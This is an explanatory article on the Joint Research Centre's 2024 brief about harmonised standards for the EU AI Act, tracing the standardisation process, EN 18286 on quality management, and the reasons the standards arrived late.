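# The Joint Research Centre's 2024 report on standards for the EU AI Act, and the delays that followed

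## How technical standards fit into the EU AI Act

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* is a policy brief of about seven pages that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published in October 2024. It covers the technical standards meant to support the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Josep Soler Garrido, Sarah de Nigris and five colleagues wrote it to help the people drafting those standards match them to the Act's final text, and they wanted the standards published well before August 2026. They state in a disclaimer that the views are purely their own and not necessarily the Commission's official position.

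The Joint Research Centre is part of the European Commission and gives scientific and technical advice to the rest of it, including the AI Office, the department that supervises how the Act is put into practice. The standards themselves are written by JTC 21, a joint committee that two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021 (CENELEC handles electrotechnical standards, CEN most other fields). In reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025, the Commission said that seven of its officials were non-voting observers on the committee, five of them from the AI Office. Joint Research Centre staff had followed the committee's work too, and in February 2025 they helped the Commission review all the draft standards. The 2024 brief did not bind JTC 21 or the Commission, and is probably best read as informed advice from inside the institution that will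 later accept or refuse the standards.

### High-risk systems and what they must do

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets transparency requirements for some others and leaves most alone. Its most detailed requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups.

Annex III systems are high-risk because of what they are used for. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, and the rules for these systems were first due to apply on 2 August 2026. An Annex I system is high-risk if it is a product covered by existing EU product law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The rules for these systems were first due to apply on 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the Annex III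 date to December 2027 and the Annex I date to August 2028.

Both groups face the same core requirements, which fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market:

- Article 9: a risk management system that identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduces them.
- Article 10: governance of the system's data, including how representative, correct and complete the datasets are.
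- Article 11: technical documentation.
- Article 12: logs of what the system does in operation.
- Article 13: information that lets the organisations using the system understand its outputs and limits.
- Article 14: human oversight, so that people can control the system and override it.
- Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17: a quality management system for the provider's own organisation, including monitoring after sale.

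Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements.

Most of these articles set a goal and leave the method open. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure and names no metric. The provider must declare the level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 9 likewise requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". In their guide *Standard Setting* (2023, updated 2025), Pouget, Holtman and Emborg ask to whom it must be acceptable. They draw a comparison with food safety, where experts can declare a food safe if its lead content is below a certain number of parts per million. They doubt that anyone can write similar thresholds for high-risk AI, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience with stable product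 types. They expect the standards to prescribe processes instead, which people with the right expertise will have to carry out. If they are right, the standards will narrow what counts as "appropriate" but will not define it with a number.

The broad wording is deliberate. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, the European standards that standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. One advantage is that the standards bodies can update a standard as technology changes without a change to the law.

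The AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to attest to compliance with fundamental rights, according to Gornet and Maxwell (2024) in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*. They argue that standards cannot certify this compliance, because whether someone has violated a right depends too much on context and a court must decide it. They think standards can still encourage good practice. On their view, a standard could set out how to test a hiring tool for bias, but following it would not settle whether a particular rejection was unlawful discrimination.

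### From request to citation

A harmonised standard takes six years on average, three of them for drafting and consensus-building, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025), which calls the process "much too slow". CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a 2026 paper defending their record, breaks the time down by stage.

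The Commission begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision that lists the topics to cover and sets a delivery date. It consults the standards bodies and other interested groups on a draft, which representatives of EU governments must approve. The standards bodies can refuse a request, but according to Pouget and colleagues they usually accept, even when they doubt they can meet the date. This stage took 1.7 years on average in 2024. For the AI Act, the Commission adopted a request in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025. It asked for standards on ten topics, which roughly follow the articles above and add conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC object that they cannot begin drafting until a request is complete, but JTC 21 first met in June 2021 to start work in anticipation of this one.

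Working groups of experts inside the committee draft the standards. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and CEN and CENELEC do not pay them. A draft moves on only when the experts reach consensus, so a dispute over scope or content can delay it for a long time. In 2024, harmonised standards that CEN and CENELEC wrote from scratch took 3.1 years on average, and those based on texts from the global bodies ISO and IEC took 4.4. (Both figures appear to run up to publication, and so to include the enquiry and the vote.) Soler Garrido and colleagues expected standards written from scratch to cover most of the Act's core requirements, so 3.1 years is the more relevant figure here. Standards written from scratch with no law behind them took 2.6 years. CEN and CENELEC blame the difference on extra checks of harmonised standards, often by consultants whom the Commission hires. For the AI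 Act, the Commission decided to do the checking itself.

When a draft is complete, CEN and CENELEC open it to a public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote. In Austria, for example, Austrian Standards publishes the draft and gives anyone six weeks to comment, after which a national committee decides the country's position. Different countries often want opposite changes. The working group can look for a compromise, or reject a comment and risk that country voting against the standard later. If the response is very hostile, the group may have to rewrite large parts of the draft and hold a second enquiry. It can also cut the disputed material, which is faster, but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

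The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and a rejection can lead to another round of drafting. The vote has traditionally taken two months, but under the changes in CEN and CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, this will drop to four weeks from the last quarter of 2026. From early 2027, a draft that passes its enquiry and needs no technical changes will normally skip the vote.

Publication is mostly administrative. Under CEN procedure, a text counts as ratified one month after a positive vote, and national bodies have four weeks to prepare translations. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard, usually for sale. Publication alone does not give the standard legal effect under the Act.

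The Commission now assesses whether the published text satisfies both the request and the law. It has little choice, because in the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their drafting and check the result. The Commission plans to use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, which requires, among other things, that the text leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. A standard that fails may have to go back for revision.

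If the standard passes, the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. In 2024, the average time from a standard's publication to its citation was 1.2 years, including 0.9 years at the Commission. CEN and CENELEC report that the Commission's part had fallen to 0.7 years by 2026. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

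At these average speeds, a home-grown standard that the Commission requested in May 2023 would be published around the middle of 2026 and cited some time in 2027. JTC 21 and the Commission therefore had to work much faster than normal to meet the original date of August 2026. The field had few earlier standards to copy, although the committee's early start should have helped.

### What a cited standard does

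Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to a cited harmonised standard "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The 2026 amendment to Article 40 keeps this sentence. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains in its public guidance on AI standards that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a system's conformity has to disprove it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant", which seems a little strong for a presumption that an authority can rebut.

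The standards are voluntary. A provider may interpret the Act itself, with help from lawyers or industry guides, and show compliance in its own way. Gornet and Maxwell think this freedom is limited in practice, because showing compliance another way takes more time and money, so companies that want to stay competitive end up following the standards.

The presumption of conformity also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. A provider that follows a cited standard on data governance, for example, is not thereby presumed to meet the Act's accuracy requirements. The Commission can also exclude part of a standard when it cites it. Each cited standard will include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, so providers should be able to see which requirements it does not cover.

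A standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a draft, or a published standard still awaiting the Commission's assessment, may build a better system and collect useful evidence, but authorities do not have to give that evidence special weight. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications.

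### A CV-screening tool with and without a standard

Software that scores candidates from their job applications and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist is high-risk according to the European Commission's *Employment* examples, even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. A product that only organises information from CVs into a searchable database would not be high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task.

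Under Article 43, providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their own conformity, without an outside body. The procedure is the same whether or not a standard exists. A provider must first set up a quality management system and write the technical documentation. It then checks, as the guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* describes, that both exist and that the system's design and monitoring plan match the documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules.

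If there were a cited standard on accuracy, the company would follow its method for choosing metrics and thresholds, run the tests and keep the required evidence. This would still take work, since Soler Garrido and colleagues did not expect standards to fix a metric for every system. But a regulator who later questioned the tool's accuracy would have to show that the tool fell short of Article 15.

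Without a standard, a company whose tool ranks job applicants must decide for itself what accuracy means. It could measure agreement with experienced recruiters or how well the people hired later perform, and a tool might do well on one measure and badly on the other. The company must also decide how large a difference in error rates between men and women it can tolerate, set thresholds, and write down why they are "appropriate". A competitor could reach different answers in good faith, and a regulator could reject either company's reasoning.

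A missing standard would not keep this tool off the market, though it would make compliance more expensive and less certain. It would affect some other providers more. A company selling a high-risk biometric system may assess the system's compliance itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists, it must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. Some Annex I product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment when they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if the standards or common specifications they apply also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

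## What the report said the standards must contain

The 2024 brief builds on a comparison that the Joint Research Centre published in May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) checked how far the standards that JTC 21 was then considering covered the draft's requirements. They found that the international standards among them partly covered the requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. To help fill the gaps, they pointed to other existing standards or suggested additions to the scope of future European ones.

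Two international standards matter most here. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. According to *AI Cards* (2024), a paper on documenting AI systems and their risks, the Joint Research Centre's analysis found both insufficient for the Act. (It must have relied on a draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which came out only in December 2023.)

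Soler Garrido returned to the published versions in a May 2024 webinar, the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), and listed four problems. The two standards had different objectives and terms from the Act, including a different definition of risk. They focused on organisations and paid little attention to products. They offered mostly guidance, with few requirements, and they left gaps in technical coverage. His next slide named six qualities that harmonised standards should have, and the brief repeated them five months later with small changes of wording.

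### Six characteristics

The Joint Research Centre authors based their list on the Act's final text and the Commission's request. They wanted the standards to:

- address the risks that AI poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights;
- treat AI systems as products, and cover them from the first idea through to monitoring and updates after sale;
- contain clear requirements that an assessor can verify;
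- apply across sectors and types of system as far as possible, with extra requirements for particular ones where necessary;
- keep up with current techniques, including high-risk systems that have a general-purpose AI model as a component;
- fit together, with cross-references and an explicit treatment of trade-offs between requirements.

An accuracy test that suits a tumour detector is useless for ranking job applicants, so a standard that covers both has to stay fairly general. The report therefore says that a standard should specify how a provider chooses its measures, which criteria it must apply and what evidence it must keep. For six of the ten topics in the request, the report acknowledges that a standard cannot or need not set specific measures for every system. This is close to what Pouget and colleagues predicted.

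The report said that a standard containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. But it also said that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be "highly counterproductive".

JTC 21 seems to have followed the preference for broad standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how to assess robustness under the Act, found that the work on robustness standards was mainly general, with little sign of specifications for particular sectors. That should keep the number of standards down, but it leaves each provider more to work out.

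### Ten deliverables

The table condenses the brief's short entry on each of the ten topics. "None named" means the entry mentions no existing international work.

| Topic | What the brief asks for | What existing work offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A risk management system for products, with test evidence that it deals with all relevant foreseeable risks | Little from ISO/IEC, whose approach is "very different"; standards for other EU product laws are a better model | A focus on risks to people, including their fundamental rights |
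| Data governance and quality | Data measures that match the identified risks, and evidence for the choice of quality metrics | ISO/IEC work that supports broader organisational objectives | Methods for handling bias and for making data representative, correct and complete |
| Record keeping | A minimum set of logged information, such as timestamps, versions and user actions, and requirements for a logging plan | None named | Not stated |
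| Transparency | Information that lets the organisation using a system understand its outputs, limits and risks | An ISO/IEC taxonomy of transparency information, then unfinished | Requirements on the scope and structure of the documents |
| Human oversight | A method for selecting, implementing and testing oversight measures | None named | Not stated |
| Accuracy | A method for choosing metrics and thresholds and showing that they are appropriate | Standards in progress for language and computer vision systems | Requirements that apply to every type of system |
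| Robustness | Criteria for choosing robustness measures, and conditions for testing them | ISO/IEC techniques for certain types of system | Requirements that apply to every type of system |
| Cybersecurity | A security risk assessment and mitigation plan, with objectives that tests can verify | The ISO/IEC 27000 family, for the underlying IT; some guidance on AI-specific threats | Requirements on attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data |
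| Quality management | A system that covers the whole product life cycle and all of Article 17 | Some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 | A focus on products and on the risks that the Act addresses |
| Conformity assessment | Procedures for checking high-risk systems, and criteria for the assessors' competence | General principles from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment | Practical rules for applying those principles to high-risk AI |

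The authors thought some international work could be useful, including the transparency taxonomy, which could be "a solid foundation" if it covered risks to individuals and society. ISO and IEC published the taxonomy in 2025. JTC 21 also turned to ISO/IEC for record keeping, for which the brief had named no international work. By December 2025 an ISO/IEC standard on logging was open for public enquiry, according to *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), a bulletin on AI standards from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). International work was least useful for risk management.

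### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

The report's main objection concerns the meaning of "risk". ISO 31073, ISO's vocabulary of risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and a note adds that the effect can be good, bad or both. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) finds that ISO's definition centres on an organisation's objectives, while the Act's concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

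Tatjana Evas, a Commission official who worked on both Joint Research Centre documents, told the 2024 webinar that the Act's definition of risk matches those in other EU product laws and in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards. ISO therefore has a suitable concept of risk for products, but the AI standards in question are based on a different one.

The CV-screening tool from the previous section shows why the definition matters. Suppose it gives lower scores to people with career breaks, most of whom are women. A company that starts from its own objectives, such as winning large customers and avoiding lawsuits, would count the skewed scores as a risk only as far as they threaten those objectives. If few rejected applicants would find out or sue, it could rate the risk as low. It could also buy insurance, which would protect the company but not the applicants.

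Under Article 9, the company has to start from the applicants:

1. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Here the obvious one is discrimination.
2. It estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The chance of a lawsuit plays no part in this.
3. It removes or reduces the risk through design as far as technically feasible, perhaps by retraining the model without the data on career breaks.
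4. It adds controls for any risk that it cannot eliminate, such as a human review of low scores. It also gives employers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.
5. It tests the tool before sale against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance.
6. After sale, it uses monitoring data to evaluate the risks again.

The company must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which could matter if employers use it to pick apprentices. A conscientious company might take the same measures under either definition. The choice of definition matters when protecting applicants would cost the company more than it expects to lose by not protecting them.

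The objection applies only partly to ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society, as *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out. A company following the standard therefore cannot ignore people outside it, and the 2024 brief claims only that international standards "tend to" focus on organisations. But *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* also notes that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. A company could carefully assess the harm to applicants, but the standard would not specify how much harm is unacceptable.

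The OECD (2026) describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that any organisation can customise. The brief's reasoning implies that such guidance could not give a presumption of conformity even if it defined risk as the Act does.

### Quality management in the finished standard

One of the ten entries, on quality management, can now be compared with a finished standard, EN 18286. This is the first standard published in support of the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. Its citation took effect in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the version that went to public enquiry, shows the drafters' approach. The final version covers much the same topics, judging by the summary in *BS EN 18286:2026* from BSI, the British standards body, though individual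 clauses may have changed.

According to the brief, the standards should focus on the risks that the Act addresses. The draft uses the Act's definition of risk and counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, including psychological or economic harm. It requires a risk management system that aims at "a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights". A separate clause covers risks to the quality management system itself, such as a shortage of expertise, and a note warns providers not to confuse the two kinds of risk.

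The drafters changed the meaning of "quality". In ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. In the draft, it means the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". Under this definition, a hiring tool that discriminates unlawfully would be of poor quality even if recruiters liked it.

The brief also asked for coverage of the full product life cycle and all of Article 17. The draft covers inception to retirement, including suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex matches its clauses to all thirteen points in Article 17(1), but the risk management point is covered only if the provider also uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9. A company that follows only EN 18286 would have to show that compliance separately. The annex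 marks Article 17(2), which makes the requirements proportionate to the provider's size, as not covered.

The report had also called for the standard to be compatible with existing quality systems. Under the draft, a medical device maker can build the new requirements into the system it already runs under ISO 13485, the quality standard for its industry.

The brief advised using the relevant clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 while keeping the focus on the Act, and the drafters did roughly this. Notes in the draft identify the clauses on management's duties, quality policy and quality objectives as modified versions of clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, with criteria that reflect the regulatory purpose. One clause, on documenting failures to meet requirements, is identical. The brief had suggested referring to ISO/IEC 42001, but the drafters copied or rewrote what they needed, so a provider does not have to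 apply the international standard as well. According to a table comparing the two, ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the draft's strategy for regulatory compliance or its chapter on operation and control.

The draft may not be as precise as the report recommended. Test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures", but the provider decides what those are. The draft only recommends consulting the people a system may affect, although this could be one of the better ways to discover harm to their rights.

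Overall, the draft closely matches the brief's entry. The match is only modest evidence of foresight in the brief, because both texts follow Article 17 and Joint Research Centre staff helped review the drafts.

### A few European standards among many

Shortly before the brief came out, JTC 21 published an overview of 37 standardisation activities in support of the Act. Some were international standards for adoption in Europe and others were "home-grown" European ones. The Joint Research Centre authors expected a subset, mostly home-grown, to contain most of the general requirements and to refer to the rest for detail. A year later, *Lost in Vagueness* counted 25 ongoing activities and 15 published standards in the committee's programme, although the two counts may not cover the same things.

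The expectation about home-grown standards has held up. Besides EN 18286 itself, the enquiry draft lists five primary standards, all of them European:

- prEN 18228 on risk management (Article 9);
- prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of datasets (Article 10);
- prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14);
- prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness (Article 15);
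- prEN 18282 on cybersecurity (Article 15).

The draft also names four supporting standards. Those on bias and computer vision are European, and those on logging and language systems come from ISO/IEC.

This was a fairly safe prediction in October 2024. A month earlier, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) had reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". The committee had also approved work on European standards for quality management and conformity assessment.

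An ISO/IEC standard does not become a harmonised European standard just because CEN and CENELEC adopt it. In January 2024, however, the law firm DLA Piper, in *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024), expected them to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which would "therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard". JTC 21 put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption in November 2025, but ETUC explained that it does not cover all the Act's quality management requirements and that EN 18286 would serve as the harmonised standard.

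The case for relying more on international standards is reasonable and rests mostly on cost. A company that sells worldwide may now have to follow two sets of standards on the same subject. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where a provider might use ISO/IEC 27090 abroad and prEN 18282 in the EU. The provider would have to work out how the requirements correspond, with no authority to confirm the result. The paper nevertheless considers ISO/IEC 42001 "structurally unsuited" to replace EN 18286, because it manages risk to the organisation, whereas EN 18286 manages risk to people outside it.

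The 2024 averages do not support speed as an argument for using ISO and IEC texts, since standards based on them took longer, although the brief concedes that writing a standard from scratch can take a long time. Adopting a finished text, such as ISO/IEC 42001, should have been quicker, but that would have left part of Article 17 uncovered, and someone would still have had to write the rest. Reusing individual clauses, as the drafters of EN 18286 did, seems a sensible compromise. BSI tells companies that already apply ISO/IEC 42001 that they can use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations, which should remove some of the duplicated work.

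### Timing

The Joint Research Centre's report acknowledged that JTC 21 was behind. It described the process as "slower than anticipated by standardisation stakeholders" and attributed this to difficulty agreeing which new standards to write and what each should cover. These disputes had been "testing the limits of decision-making processes in standardisation committees". Still, the report said that many of the standards were being drafted and that consensus on fundamental topics was starting to emerge.

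The report was mildly optimistic about the timetable. It said that, with the Act adopted, "drafting of future harmonised standards is expected to move into its final stages". The report called it "crucial" that the standards be "available and published well before August 2026", to give providers enough time to prepare. It said drafting had to progress "in a fast and steady manner in the next few months" to meet that date.

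Only the sentence about final stages resembles a forecast, and it has no date. The statement about August 2026 describes what providers needed and does not predict that they would get it. The brief gives no expected completion date or readiness score for any single standard, so a reader could not tell whether, for example, risk management was ahead of cybersecurity. This may be partly because drafts are confidential. The brief also gives no probability that the standards would be ready in time and no fallback if they were late, although the Act already allowed the Commission to adopt common specifications.

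"Published" is also ambiguous, since it could mean publication by CEN and CENELEC or citation in the Official Journal. The average gap between the two in 2024 was 1.2 years. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have had to publish the standards by about May 2025, about seven months after the brief, for the Commission to cite them by August 2026.

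## Why the standards came late

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to adopt standards on ten topics by April 2025. They missed that deadline on every topic. The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came in July 2026, when most of the others were still not close to adoption.

### Three deadlines

Official documents and press reports give different dates for the standards. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat circulated by the Council of the EU, gives April 2025 as the deadline in the 2023 request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced that request, gives August 2025. Cynthia Kroet's Euronews report *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* had already given August 2025 as the scheduled date in April of that year, perhaps because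 a draft of the new request was circulating.

August 2025 is a strange deadline for a decision signed in late June 2025. The decision also gave the standards bodies two months to update their work programme, so the update would have been due only about a week before the standards. JTC 21's presentation listed August 2026 as the new deadline, and JTC 21 treated it as such in practice. That date fits better with the decision's expiry on 28 February 2027, six months after the end of August 2026. The year in the decision may be a mistake or a leftover from an earlier draft.

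CEN and CENELEC told the Commission of "significant delays" in their half-yearly report of September 2024, a month before the Joint Research Centre published its brief. In April 2025, when even the first drafts were not ready, the two bodies admitted the delay publicly, telling Euronews that the work would "extend into 2026".

The revised request did not reduce the work. The Commission kept the same ten topics and updated the technical requirements to match the Act's final text. It also asked for progress reports every three months, and stressed that public authorities should take part at every stage, so that they would not object to the standards afterwards.

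The new deadline left no room for further delay, because the rules for Annex III systems were then due to apply on 2 August 2026 and the Commission would still have had to assess and cite any standards that arrived that month. By September 2025, JTC 21 expected its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, so it already thought it might miss the new deadline too.

### The October 2025 measures

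CEN and CENELEC's technical boards met on 14–16 October 2025 and agreed on what they called an exceptional package, intended to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

First, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally do this themselves, would receive each text "for information and final comments" before it went to public enquiry.

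The second change let a draft skip the formal vote if its enquiry result was positive. JTC 21 would then address the comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. The change goes further than the general reform planned for early 2027, which covers only drafts that need no technical changes.

The objection to both changes is that they weaken consensus, which is much of the justification for letting private bodies write rules with legal effect. Most of the experts would see the six drafts only when they were nearly finished. If a consumer group then found a serious flaw during the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the text and promise to fix it later. Meanwhile, companies would build their compliance work around the first version.

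Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes "heated debates" among the committee's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and has followed the standards closely, sees a tension between finishing in time for August 2026 and producing sound standards with broad support. He does not single out the October package.

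CEN-CENELEC replied that the package was temporary and that the boards had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. It said the working groups would still see every draft and the enquiry would remain open to everyone. The Commission backed the measures at JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC.

This reply is more convincing about the drafting group than about the vote. Small groups often write the first full version of a technical text, and the others could still comment on it. But an open enquiry is worth much less if the comments cannot change the version that companies will use. This matters less if JTC 21 rarely uses the shortcut, and it seems not to have used it for its first standard.

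### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry. The enquiry draft is dated October 2025, and the enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. The catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gave 11 June 2026 as the date of "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" and 4 August as the publication date. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July.

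The standard probably did have a formal vote. It was adopted on 12 July, a month and a day after its approval on 11 June, which fits CEN's one-month wait between a positive vote and ratification. More than four months passed between the end of the enquiry and the approval, which also suggests that JTC 21 worked through the comments first. But the catalogue gives 11 June as both the start and the end of the approval stage, so the label could refer to an administrative step instead of a vote.

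The Commission quickly cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the decision's publication in the Official Journal. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, says the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

The standard went from adoption to legal effect in about three months, while the average gap between publication and citation in 2024 was 1.2 years. One likely reason is that the Commission did much of its checking early. It reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, and by November it had decided to assess every requested standard before the public enquiry. If the Commission rejects a draft at that stage, the drafters can still change the text easily. But the early assessment can also delay a draft before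 the enquiry, as happened with cybersecurity.

### The other drafts

The table shows where the other main drafts stood in December 2025, according to ETUC. The dates in the last column were planned at that time, and JTC 21 was updating its calendar regularly.

| Subject | Draft | Stage in December 2025 | Next step planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working group finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft, and reviewing the scope | Finished draft by mid-December 2025 |
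| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In progress, with "more contributions needed" | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Bias | European standard | In progress | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Logging | ISO/IEC DIS 24970 | Public enquiry open | Enquiry closes 10 February 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Internal committee ballot starting | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 |
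| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Internal committee ballot starting | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Comprehensive redraft after a review by the Commission | New version before Christmas 2025; comments resolved by the end of January 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | European standard | Editorial team restarted | Draft in December 2025; enquiry by February 2026 |

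EN 18286 took about nine months from the start of its enquiry to adoption. At the same pace, the two parts of prEN 18229 would be adopted in October and November 2026 if their enquiries opened on time, and the conformity assessment standard in about November. These dates would just meet the fourth-quarter target. The standards on data quality and bias still had no working draft in December 2025, so they would almost certainly miss the target without a shortcut.

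The risk management standard, prEN 18228, may matter most, because EN 18286 does not cover that requirement on its own. To finish prEN 18228 sooner, the working group set aside some contributions and planned to use them from 2026 in a separate catalogue of risks. CEN's catalogue entry for EN 18286, which records its approval in June 2026, still lists prEN 18228 as under development.

### The causes

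Most explanations for the delay come from people with a stake in the matter. JTC 21's presentation lists the novelty and technical complexity of the standards, the time needed for consensus, and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. The Commission told the November 2025 plenary that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Smith also cites complexity and consensus, along with the standards bodies' limited resources and "an already tight timeline".

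The timeline probably deserves more of the blame than it usually gets. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 about 15 months after the April 2025 deadline, but that was 3.1 years after the Commission's request, which is the 2024 average for a harmonised standard written from scratch. The Commission had also made the request more than a year before the Act was final. The final text came out in July 2024, which left the drafters about nine months to match their work to it, and very few committees could have done that in time.

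Still, JTC 21 had a head start of almost two years, so it should have done better than average. Disputes over scope, the cause the Joint Research Centre named in its 2024 brief, best explain where that time went. The trade unions' newsletter did not report until September 2024 that the committee had approved work on its own quality management standard. If that decision was recent, the drafting, enquiry and approval took about two years, which is fast.

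The disputes continued after the brief. In its February 2025 review, the European Commission found problems with the standards' structure, scope and level of technical detail, and with how they fitted together. In December 2025, the working group on risk management was still clarifying which organisations its standard would apply to.

The novelty of the subject contributed to the delay, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the arguments about scope, because a committee with an established standard to copy has less to argue about. JTC 21 had ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirements. Smith says that on some other topics the Commission was asking for standards where no state of the art existed.

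But novelty cannot fully explain the delays, since the EU has had similar ones with much more familiar products. Smith cites a cement standard that has been under revision for over a decade. He also points to the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, which had no harmonised standards until 2025. Until then, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

JTC 21 seems to have had plenty of people to comment on drafts and too few to write them, so the complaints about too many newcomers and too little expertise can both be true. Commenting takes unpaid experts far less time than drafting. About 200 people registered for the November 2025 plenary, and one draft attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration. At the same time, the group working on datasets was asking for more contributions, and the conformity assessment team had to be restarted.

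The secretariat's own remedies also suggest a shortage of people able to write standards. In September 2025 it asked national standards bodies to support newly appointed experts and to submit high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus. AFNOR, the French standards body, was developing training for current and future committee members, but in December 2025 it was still asking them what they needed, more than four years after JTC 21 first met. The small drafting group set up in October seems a sensible response to the shortage, even if it weakened consensus.

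The unrealistic deadline probably explains most of the failure to deliver by April 2025, and the disputes over scope explain why the committee gained so little from starting early. The shortage of experienced drafters seems to matter more for the standards that were furthest behind in late 2025, especially data quality and conformity assessment. This weighting is tentative because JTC 21's working documents are confidential and nobody has published a breakdown of where the time went.

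### Closed meetings and the Ombudsman's inquiry

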